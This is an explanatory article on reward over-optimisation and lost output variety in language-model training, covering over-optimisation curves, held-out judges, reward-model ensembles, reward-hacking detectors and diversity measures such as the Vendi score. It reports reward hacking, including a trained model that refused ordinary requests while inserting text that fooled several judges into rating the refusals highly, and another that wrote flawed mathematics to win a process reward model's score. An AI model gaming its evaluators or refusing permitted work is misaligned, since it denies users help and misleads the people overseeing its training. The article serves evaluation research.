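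The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Training keeps the probability ratio between two equally useful answers as it was in the reference model, unless there is typicality bias, which raises the ratio to a power greater than 1. If α/β = 4, the power is 5, so a 60/40 split in the reference model becomes 88/12 and a 9 to 1 ratio becomes 59,049 to 1. Because the bias breaks ties between equally good answers, it should matter most for jokes, stories and other tasks that have many of them.

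To measure α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more probable answer in each pair tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. α was clearly above zero whether they estimated probability with Llama 3.1 405B Base (0.57 ± 0.07) or GLM 4.5 Base (0.65 ± 0.07).

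This is good evidence that raters favour text to which a language model assigns high probability, but weaker evidence that they favour familiarity for its own sake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and the clearer one may be both more helpful and more probable.

The measured α also doesn't fit directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured log probability per token (a word or part of one), whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If 0.57 applies to the per-token average, a 100-token answer at β = 0.1 has a power of only about 1.06, which would turn a 60/40 split into roughly 61/39. For a three-token answer, the power is 2.9 and the split becomes 76/24. On this reading, typicality bias could strongly affect names and other very short answers but affect long ones much less, unless β is very small.

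Collecting more ratings won't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, because the raters themselves are biased. A reward model can therefore accurately predict what people choose and still push a language model towards clichés.

### How training can overshoot

The formulas above describe the best possible model, but training has to reach it through many small updates. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) study ordinary gradient ascent on the expected return, or average score, with no penalty. They show that the updates can favour whichever answer is already most likely.

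In one analysis, the push an answer receives equals its current probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the average. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and a wrong answer has 20%. Correct answers score 1 and the wrong one scores 0, so the average is 0.8 and both correct answers exceed it by 0.2. The first receives a push of 0.10 and the second only 0.06. The first answer's lead therefore grows although it is no better, and its larger probability gives it a further advantage in later updates.

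This could explain why the model choosing between 1 and 2 ended up giving the same number nearly every time. Sinha and colleagues also tested GRPO on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. The trained model put most of its probability on one region, even though training included an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability more evenly.

Sinha and colleagues call collapse "inevitable" under this objective and say it occurs even when rewards are equal. Both claims need qualification. If every possible answer had the same score, none would exceed the average and nothing would change. When some answers are wrong, training updates shrink as the wrong answers disappear, so the ratio between the probabilities of two correct answers grows more and more slowly. A KL penalty also changes the objective and pulls this ratio back towards that of the reference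 model. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes collapse but say it needs careful tuning. Their solution, which scales each reward by how rarely its outcome occurs, is discussed in a later section with other ways of rewarding variety.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, identifies another way training can overshoot when answers can only be right or wrong. Without a penalty, every mixture of correct answers has the same average score of 1, so maximising the score does not require a varied one. With a penalty, as its weight β falls towards zero, the optimum approaches a desirable target, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and its correct answers in their original proportions.

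A real neural network may be unable to match that target exactly. Training then trades correctness against keeping the original proportions, and lowering β gives correctness more weight. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One model is correct 93% of the time and closely follows the original proportions. Another is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. The second model scores better on the objective once β falls below about 0.064, which is within the range developers commonly use.

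This may help explain why training on verifiable rewards often improves a model's first attempt at a problem but lowers its chance of getting at least one correct answer in k attempts (pass@k) when k is large. A model that repeats one approach gains little from extra attempts. Dymetman supports this explanation with theory and small artificial examples, so it remains a hypothesis about large models.

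### Why a non-zero probability is not enough

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, they train one model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to catch them. They add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus to both models' objectives to keep training stable, and in an appendix they offer a proof that these additions also prevent mode collapse.

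An exponential is always greater than zero, so if the reference model gives every output some probability, π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) is also greater than zero for every output. The optimal model therefore has full support, meaning that it gives every output a nonzero probability. Juneja and colleagues conclude that it cannot collapse onto one output or a small set of them.

The mathematics is correct, but full support is a very weak guarantee. In the earlier 22,000-to-1 example, the less likely answer has a non-zero probability, yet someone who asked 1,000 times would have only about a 4% chance of seeing it. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, including nonsense, so even a badly collapsed model has full support.

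Juneja and colleagues acknowledge in a remark after the proof that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as the penalty's weight, β, approaches zero. They set the weights of both the penalty and the entropy bonus to 0.01. The entropy bonus helps a little, because its weight adds to β, so the exponential divides the score by 0.02 instead of 0.01. But a difference of 1 in expected score would still multiply the odds in favour of the higher-scoring output by about 5 × 10²¹. Variety is useful only if the alternatives are probable enough to appear in the number of answers people request.

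## Testing whether a higher score still means better output

A tester can detect failure (a), in which individual outputs get worse while the proxy score rises, by comparing the proxy score with a held-out judge's ratings at several points in training. A single comparison at the end may show that the score exaggerates quality, but not whether the last part of training made the outputs better or worse.

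### Comparing two scores during training

The test requires the reference model, the proxy score and a held-out judge.

1. Save checkpoints (copies of the model) at regular intervals during training.
2. Choose prompts that the model did not train on. Generate answers to them from the reference model and every checkpoint, with the same sampling settings.
3. Score all the answers with the proxy and with the held-out judge.
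4. Estimate each checkpoint's KL divergence from the reference model.
5. Put the two scores on comparable scales. For each, subtract the reference model's average and divide by the standard deviation.
6. Plot both scores against KL divergence or its square root. Look for the point where the held-out score stops rising while the proxy score continues to rise.
7. Read answers from before and after that point.

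If the developer selects among outputs instead of training the model, the tester can vary the number of candidates instead of comparing checkpoints. The tester can generate one large pool of answers per prompt and use it to estimate the result of picking the best of any smaller number.

The warning sign of over-optimisation is a held-out curve that flattens or falls. A widening gap between the two curves does not prove over-optimisation. In the first section's example with normally distributed noise, the winner's score was twice its quality, yet selecting from more candidates kept improving quality.

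Small falls in win rate are hard to distinguish from chance. If a judge compares two equally good checkpoints on 1,000 prompts, the win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a result of 48% rather than 50% is weak evidence of a decline. An outsider who has only the reference model and the finished model can still compare those two. The comparison would reveal a net loss of quality, but it would miss a fall that only partly reversed an earlier rise.

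### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton established this way of measuring the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings of so many outputs would have cost too much, so they instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" standard, whose score they defined as true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

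The gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and measure the gold score from the initial model's average. Two formulas fit the results:

- picking the best of n answers: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the method, so values from one formula cannot be used in the other.

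Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n selection. The formula becomes d − 0.25d², which is highest at d = a/(2b) = 2, where d² = 4 nats. Reaching 4 nats takes 148 candidates, according to the first section's formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| Candidates per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
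| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

Ten candidates already provide 83% of the largest possible gain. The peak is also broad, so a tester has to measure well past it to be confident that quality has begun to fall.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 candidates and then tested it on up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

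The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1, and small changes in b move the peak a long way. If a = 1, the peak is at 7.4 nats when b = 0.5 and at 20 nats when b = 0.4. A tester who fits the curve to early checkpoints could therefore misjudge the peak badly and should keep measuring. The formula also fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

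Larger proxy reward models led to higher peaks in the gold score and slower declines afterwards. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Normally distributed noise alone would not have caused a fall.

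"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also warns against using KL divergence to compare different methods. A model can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n selection did for the same gain. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

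Direct alignment methods, which have no separate reward model, produce similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 as the held-out judge and measured how often it preferred the model's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

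### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

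The formula contains two limits, and the smaller one applies. The first grows with the square root of KL divergence, so a model that stays close to the reference model cannot improve much, however good the proxy is. This agrees with the early rise that Gao and colleagues observed. The second limit comes from the data, because a finite set of comparisons contains information about a finite number of answers. Once KL divergence exceeds the data term, moving further from the reference model cannot raise the maximum possible quality and risks over-optimisation.

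The data limit rises very slowly as comparisons are added. If p = 1, the two limits meet at 7.1 nats with 600 comparisons and at 13.3 nats with 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data raises the ceiling on quality by only 37%. Nobody knows p for a real system, so the formula is better for judging how the safe amount of optimisation changes with data than for setting an exact limit.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts. With noise-free labels, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score. It fitted better than the alternatives they tried for the two larger proxies, but a curve based on ln M fitted about as well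 for the smallest.

This work changes the advice about where to expect the peak more than it changes the curves. The formula describes the best attainable gain, so it levels off and does not show how fast quality declines after the peak. The 2022 curves are still the ones to use for that. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from the reference model instead of training a new one, and they list human preferences and actual training as what to test next.

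### Choosing a held-out judge

A real system has no gold score. Every available judge makes mistakes, and it matters most whether they are the same mistakes the proxy makes.

| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | Closest to the people the system serves | Expensive, and appearances can mislead people |
| Larger reward model | Cheap enough to score every checkpoint | Often learned from ratings similar to the proxy's |
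| Language-model judge | Cheap, and can apply detailed instructions | Text that exploits one model may exploit others |
| Automatic check | Does not depend on anyone's impression | Exists only for tasks such as mathematics and code |

Even a human panel can misjudge output. Gao and colleagues mention an early experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. Raters who can check facts, run code or take their time are less likely to make this kind of mistake.

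A second reward model can reveal some problems even if it is closely related to the proxy. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) found that optimising for one reward model did not necessarily raise the score from another trained on the same data. But comparing the two scores will not reveal errors that both models learned from that data.

Testers should also check the judge against human ratings before relying on it, measuring agreement separately for each prompt. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites Landesberg's audit of 5,000 prompts, in which the overall correlation between a judge and the human labels greatly overstated the judge's ability to pick the best of four answers. Much of the agreement came from some prompts getting better answers than others. A judge can detect those differences but still be poor at ranking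 several answers to the same prompt.

### When the held-out judge is wrong too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold design with language-model judges. Their gold judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, then used these as proxy judges to train three language models. The gold judge then scored those three models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

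Some of the smaller judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most models trained against them eventually reached the maximum proxy score of 9, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold score kept rising, so the training passed the test described above. The researchers then read about 100 answers from one of the trained models, which had started as Llama 3.1 8B. It consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that led the judge to rate the refusals highly.

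GPT-4.1, a different judge, made the same mistake. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, it preferred this model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which ranked the model above Gemini 2.5. Liu and colleagues also rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against the trick, without success.

The smaller judges in these runs had learned from the gold judge's written explanations as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without those explanations, the gold score fell in the usual way. A plausible reason is that the smaller judges picked up the gold judge's weaknesses from its explanations, so text that exploited a smaller judge also worked on the gold judge.

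Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately got 87.8 and led to a visible collapse in the gold score. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge got 85.9 and led to a misleading rise.

A judge is therefore not necessarily independent of the training signal just because it did not supply it. It is safer to choose a judge from another model family, trained on different ratings, and to add a human panel or an automatic check where possible. In this experiment, the gold score improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then jumped. A tester should read the outputs after a jump like that, even though the held-out score is improving.

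### Controlling for length

A preference for longer answers is the most familiar bias that a judge and a proxy can share. Suppose a judge compares a new checkpoint with the reference model on 1,000 prompts and prefers the checkpoint's answer 600 times. The checkpoint wins 520 of the 800 comparisons in which its answer is much longer, but only 80 of the 200 in which the lengths are similar. The overall win rate of 60% suggests an improvement, but the checkpoint loses most comparisons between answers of similar length.

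Testers can compare answers of similar length, as in this example, ask for answers of a fixed length, or fit a statistical model that estimates the win rate if the answers were equally long. Each method can also remove real improvements, since a longer answer sometimes contains more useful information. It is best to report results with and without the correction, and to ask people whether the extra text helps.

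Correcting for length does not remove over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the training objective, the relationship between KL divergence and win rate changed, but win rate still declined, and the decline may have become worse. They also found that smaller models, and models that stayed closer to the reference model, relied more on length.

A correction can deal only with biases the tester has thought of. Liu and colleagues trained another model using a judge that compared pairs of answers, and this model too learned to insert text that misled judges. Arena-Hard offers a "style control" that adjusts for length and formatting, but with it switched on the model still scored 90.8% in creative writing, close to OpenAI's o3.

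### Disagreement among reward models

Another test puts the scores from several reward models on a common scale and measures how much they differ for the same answer. If the differences grow during training, the model being trained may be producing answers unlike those the reward models were trained on.

This test detects only errors that differ between the reward models. Suppose each model's score equals true quality plus an error, and part of that error is common to all the models. Averaging the scores reduces the separate parts of the errors but leaves the common part unchanged. Disagreement between the models reflects only the separate parts.

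Afrin and Shihab work out how much a common error reduces the value of an ensemble. If all the errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, then J reward models are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reward models are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. However many the developer adds, the total never reaches 2.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can use the scores alone to detect an error that all the reward models share. For example, if every model adds one point for a confident tone, a confident answer gets the same scores as an answer that is one point better. Low disagreement between the models is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right, though high disagreement is still a reason to investigate. Afrin and Shihab cite Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was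 only weakly related to its actual errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models generalised better when their members were pretrained from different random starting points than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble did better than single reward models, but some exploits still worked because every reward model in the ensemble made similar errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, use ensembles to make the training score more pessimistic, a remedy that a later section covers.

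Finding an error that the reward models share requires an outside measure of quality, which has errors of its own. If a human panel rates an answer one point too low, every reward model appears to have rated it one point too high. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve this problem if their errors are independent. The tester calculates the reward models' errors relative to each outside measure, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of errors. The outside measures' own errors cancel out on average. This works best when the two measures are of different kinds, such as an automatic check and a held-out judge, since two similar language models are likely to make similar mistakes.

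### Rephrasing the outputs

A rephrasing test estimates how much of a rise in score comes from wording. The tester rewrites the trained model's answers without changing their content and scores them again with the proxy. Score gains from favoured phrases should then disappear, leaving those from better content.

Tiwari and colleagues used this test on the model that learned to write elaborate but faulty mathematics for the Skywork process reward model. On problems from the 2025 AIME, which the model had not been trained on, its average score rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after. Rephrasing the trained model's solutions lowered the average to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain.

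Rephrasing might lower any solution's score, so the tester needs to rephrase ordinary solutions too, for comparison. When Tiwari and colleagues did this in a separate test, scores from a larger Skywork model fell by only 0.02 on average. That makes it less likely that rephrasing itself caused the earlier drop, although a comparison using the same reward model would be more convincing. The tester also needs to confirm that the meaning is unchanged. When building their test set, Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o check this and inspected cases with large score changes themselves.

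The other 57% of the gain was not necessarily a real improvement, because accuracy had stayed very low and rephrasing does not fix faulty reasoning. A large drop in score after rephrasing is evidence that the model has exploited the proxy's bias towards certain styles, but a small drop does not show that the answers have improved.

A companion test changes the content and keeps the style. Tiwari and colleagues inserted unjustified assumptions into solutions, which should have sharply reduced the solutions' scores. The average reduction was 0.78 for the Qwen process reward model but only 0.15 for the larger Skywork model. A reward model whose scores barely fall in response to such errors is a poor guide to quality, even if wording doesn't affect its scores.

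### Watching for a drop in correlation

If a true measure of success is available throughout training, software can monitor its correlation with the proxy score. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents a detector that calculates this correlation over a window of 50 time steps. The detector uses the early part of training to learn what correlation to expect, and raises an alarm when the current value is more than 0.5 below that.

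They combined the correlation detector with five others, which look for signs such as unusual sequences of actions or impossible scores. To test this combined system, three experts labelled 2,156 episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and other environments. They judged that 21.3% involved reward hacking, in which the system being trained exploits its score. Of the combined system's alarms, 78.4% were correct (its precision), and it found 81.7% of the hacked episodes (its recall). In 1,000 such episodes, it would catch about 174 of the 213 hacked ones, miss 39 and raise 48 false alarms. The correlation detector did about as well on its own category of hacking, with 78.9% precision and 83.4% recall.

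These results come from environments where researchers could define the true objective, such as completing a game. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs a well-defined objective and may be of limited use where people disagree about the goal. Most open-ended uses of language models have no such objective. A tester could use a held-out judge's scores instead, but the detector would then miss any error the judge shared with the proxy.

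Correlation can also raise false alarms and miss real declines in quality. If a model's answers become similar in quality, the correlation may fall simply because little variation is left to measure. And if every answer's proxy score rises by one point while its true quality falls by one point, the correlation within each window stays the same. Testers should therefore use a correlation alarm alongside the plot of average scores.

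### Why these tests miss lost variety

None of these tests can detect failure (b), because none measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. In the cat-name example, suppose the reference model chooses among 21 names with equal probability and the trained model always answers "Miso". The KL divergence rises to 3.0 nats and the average proxy score rises from 0.79 to 0.81. If the held-out judge also rates "Miso" slightly higher than the other names, its average score rises too, and the plot shows a small improvement.

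The other tests would not detect this loss of diversity. Several reward models could correctly give "Miso" a high score as a name. A one-word name leaves nothing to rephrase, and the proxy score may still correlate well with quality. Detecting the loss requires the diversity measures in the next section.

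## Measuring how much variety has been lost

A system can lose variety while its accuracy holds steady. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case from Pandey's research in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell 6.5-fold. To detect failure (b), a tester has to collect several answers to each prompt and measure how much they differ.

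### Collecting the answers

1. Choose prompts that have many good answers, including some that resemble what the system's users ask.
2. Draw at least 16 answers to each prompt, starting a new conversation each time so that the model can't see its earlier answers.
3. Use the same sampling settings, system prompt and length limit for every model in the comparison.
4. Discard incoherent answers and record how many there were.
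5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a baseline.
6. Measure variety within each prompt, using the same number of answers for every model, and then average over the prompts.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tests variety with two sets of prompts. The researchers wrote 100 prompts that ask for a random choice (rolling an imaginary die), one fact among many (a capital city in Africa), a piece of creative writing, or an opinion. They added 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, which GPT-4o selected as having many possible answers. When the researchers labelled 100 prompts themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o on 85, so a tester who selects prompts automatically should check some by hand.

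Sixteen answers are enough to reveal severe narrowing but not to find rare answers. An answer that a model gives 10% of the time has a 19% chance of never appearing in 16 attempts and a 3% chance in 32.

Sampling settings directly affect variety. A lower temperature makes the model favour likely words more strongly, and a lower top-p excludes more of the unlikely ones. Researchers often use a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. If the product uses other settings, the tester should measure variety with those too, because users see output generated with them.

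The filter in step 4 should remove broken answers but keep strange ones. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removed answers that were irrelevant, incomplete or contained leaked reasoning. The study started with 300 prompts and kept the 279 for which every model had at least 30 valid answers. It had also deleted instructions such as "write in bullet points" from the prompts, because these would have made the answers alike.

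### Choosing a baseline

| Baseline | What a difference can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Score-driven training changed the variety | Whether the reference model had the right amount |
| Earlier release | Users now get more repetitive answers than before | Which change between the releases was responsible |
| Human writers | The model's variety differs from that of a group of people | What caused the difference, and whether these people resemble the users |

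The best reference model for this purpose is usually a supervised fine-tuned model. A model straight from pretraining often needs example answers in the prompt to respond like a chatbot, and those examples affect what it writes, so Qiu and colleagues treat such models only as a rough guide.

A human baseline should consist of many people who each answer once, because one person asked 16 times for a favourite book would keep naming the same one. For *NoveltyBench*, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked to name a dappled-grey filly, they gave eight different names, including Oolong, Teazle and Greg. Five answers from GPT-4o were all variations on "Silver Mist" and "Luna". The eight researchers worked or studied at one institution, so their answers probably varied less than the public's would.

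### What the common measures miss

The simplest measure of lexical diversity is the share of distinct n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain six two-word runs, of which four are distinct, so they score 0.67. "Time is a river" and "The hours flow past like water" share no two-word runs and score 1.0, although they express much the same idea. The score also tends to fall as answers get longer, because longer texts reuse more phrases, though some versions of the measure correct for this.

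Embedding distance, usually 1 minus the similarity of two answers' embeddings, is meant to capture semantic diversity. Its main problem is that answers to the same prompt share a topic and format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. The median similarity was between 0.70 and 0.72, and 20–32% of pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that *Artificial Hivemind* had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topics don't explain all of the similarity.

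A third approach uses a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A tester can score each pair of answers as −1 for implication, 0 for neither and 1 for contradiction, then average the scores. This works best for advice and opinions, where different answers often conflict. Two completely different stories score 0 because they don't contradict each other. Two answers that contradict each other about a fact score 1, although this kind of variety is a fault.

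### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure of biodiversity to express variety as an effective number of outputs. To calculate it for *n* outputs:

1. Fill an *n* × *n* matrix with the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different.
2. Divide every entry by *n*.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ of the matrix, which add up to 1.
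4. Calculate exp(−Σ λ log λ), the exponential of their entropy.

When outputs are either identical or completely different, each group of identical outputs contributes one eigenvalue, equal to the group's share of all outputs. The other eigenvalues are zero and don't affect the score. If four outputs consist of two pairs of duplicates, the nonzero eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5, their entropy is log 2, and the score is 2.0.

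| Four outputs | Non-zero eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1.0 |
| Three identical, one different | 0.75, 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 |
| All different | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.0 |

By the Vendi score, three identical outputs and one different one count as fewer than two effective outputs because one answer dominates. Unlike average dissimilarity, the score grows in proportion to the number of equally common, unrelated answers. If a model divides its output evenly among two, four or eight such answers, the Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8, but the average dissimilarity is 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875.

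*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that the time needed to compute the score generally grows with the cube of the number of outputs, though this isn't a problem with a few dozen answers per prompt. Because the score can't exceed the number of outputs, comparing 50 answers from one model with 16 from another would be unfair.

The Vendi score depends heavily on the similarity function. Suppose a model gives 16 answers with 16 different ideas, and every pair has an embedding similarity of 0.7, about the median that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas. The score is then only 3.9, so it can't be read as the number of ideas, but it could still be useful for comparing two models on the same prompts.

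Counting ideas directly avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to, and applied the exponential-of-entropy formula to the shares. The effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but 132 answers had listed several metaphors instead of one. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86, and 85.1% used a river. Testers should therefore decide in advance how to count lists. They should also report the share of the most common idea, because an effective number near 2 can mean either two equally common ideas or one dominant idea and many rare ones.

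### Which differences people notice

Qiu and colleagues tested how well automatic measures match human perceptions of similarity. They assembled 25 metrics covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers from the *Artificial Hivemind* data on a five-point scale, with three people rating each pair. They rated overall similarity first, then rated similarity in meaning and in form (how the answer is written) separately in a second round.

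Overall ratings depended mostly on meaning, but also on form. They had a correlation of 0.714 with meaning after controlling for form, and 0.326 with form after controlling for meaning.

The embedding similarity of two whole answers had a correlation of only 0.417 with annotators' ratings of how similar the answers were in meaning. Using the same embedding model to match individual sentences between the answers raised this to 0.606. BLEU and ROUGE-L, two older measures of overlapping wording, also did better than whole-answer embeddings, at 0.538 and 0.525. Embedding similarity had no significant correlation with ratings of similarity in form (0.140), while whether both answers used lists had a much higher correlation (0.590). In one pair, the embedding similarity was 0.852, but annotators rated the answers' similarity 2 out of 5 overall and 1 out of 5 for form.

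Ninety pairs are too few to rank the metrics precisely. The researchers also edited some pairs to vary the form but not the content, which may have weakened the link between embeddings and form. Even so, a tester who relies on whole-answer embeddings will probably miss changes in layout and length that users notice immediately.

The main analysis covered 18 models. To put different metrics on one scale, Qiu and colleagues compared three average distances: between two answers by the same model to a prompt (D_same), between answers by different models to that prompt (D_between), and between random answers from the whole collection (D_random). The normalised similarity between models is

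(D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_same)

A value of 1 means that answers from two different models differ no more than two answers from the same model. For embeddings, the three distances were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895, which give a value of 0.905, the highest of all 25 metrics. Sentence matching gave 0.805 but BLEU only 0.341, so the models say similar things in different words. Opening and closing phrases gave 0.115 and 0.101, so each model has its own way of starting and ending an answer.

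Qiu and colleagues then followed five families of open models (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), with one release per family in each year from 2024 to 2026. Answers by the same model became more alike. Within-model distance changed significantly on 22 metrics and fell on 17 of them. Distance between models changed significantly on 21 metrics and rose on 14 of them, so different models did not become more alike.

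From 2024 to 2026, the sentence-matching distance between models rose by 9.6%, and the difference in their closing phrases rose by 169%. Embeddings alone would have suggested that the models were converging, because the embedding distance fell by 10.0%. Some features of layout did converge, with the difference in list use falling by 39.8%.

Several of the metrics measure related features, so the counts of metrics don't represent independent pieces of evidence. Model size and design also changed between releases, so the trend doesn't show that post-training was responsible. The study used English prompts and mostly small models, with extended reasoning switched off. Its stage-by-stage results for Olmo 3, which a later section covers, are more direct evidence about the cause.

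### Counting only good answers

Random strings of words would score extremely well on most measures of diversity. A badly trained model can therefore look more varied than a good one, and raising the temperature until the output becomes incoherent can appear to fix mode collapse. Quality-adjusted measures avoid this problem by counting variety only among acceptable answers.

*NoveltyBench* groups functionally equivalent answers together, counting two as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but new character names does not count as a new answer. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs by this rule to train a classifier and tested it on another 100. They give its accuracy as 79% in the main text and 71% in an appendix, so modest differences between models may not mean much.

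The number of distinct groups among *k* answers is the diversity score. A second score, utility, adds quality by imagining a user who reads one answer after another and has an 80% chance of continuing each time. With *p* = 0.8, it is

(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*^*k*) × Σ *p*^(*i* − 1) *u_i*

where *u_i* is the quality of the *i*th answer, from 1 to 10, or zero if the answer is equivalent to an earlier one. Over ten answers, a model that repeats one excellent answer of quality 9 has a utility of 2.0. A model that gives ten different answers of quality 3 has a utility of 3.0. One that gives five different answers of quality 8 and then repeats itself does much better, with 6.0.

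The 20 models tested are now old, but their results show why the adjustment matters. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave the most distinct answers (6.74 out of 10), but its utility was only 2.81. Gemma 2 2B gave fewer distinct answers (5.66) and had the highest utility, at 4.63. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers and a utility of 3.27. The quality ratings came from a reward model, which may favour conventional answers, so a tester should use a held-out judge here too.

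The researchers also tried rephrasing the prompt and telling the model to be original, but these helped only slightly. When they kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of the eight people. Asking for alternatives this way is a useful follow-up test. If the model gives good ones, training has made them unlikely by default but has not removed them.

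In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided subjective judgements by measuring diversity in computer programs, which can be compared by running them. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the form of the input but not what the program should do with it, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran on all the test inputs without errors and produced output. Two valid programs counted as the same if they produced the same outputs. In its simplest form, effective semantic diversity is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of programs sampled.

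Effective diversity is the number of different things a model's working programs do, divided by the total number of programs it writes. Suppose models A and B each write 32 programs. Only 4 of A's programs run, and each does something different. B has 28 that run, but they do only 10 different things. A's effective diversity is 4/32, or 12.5%, compared with 10/32, or 31%, for B, even though A's programs may look more varied and none of its working programs duplicates another.

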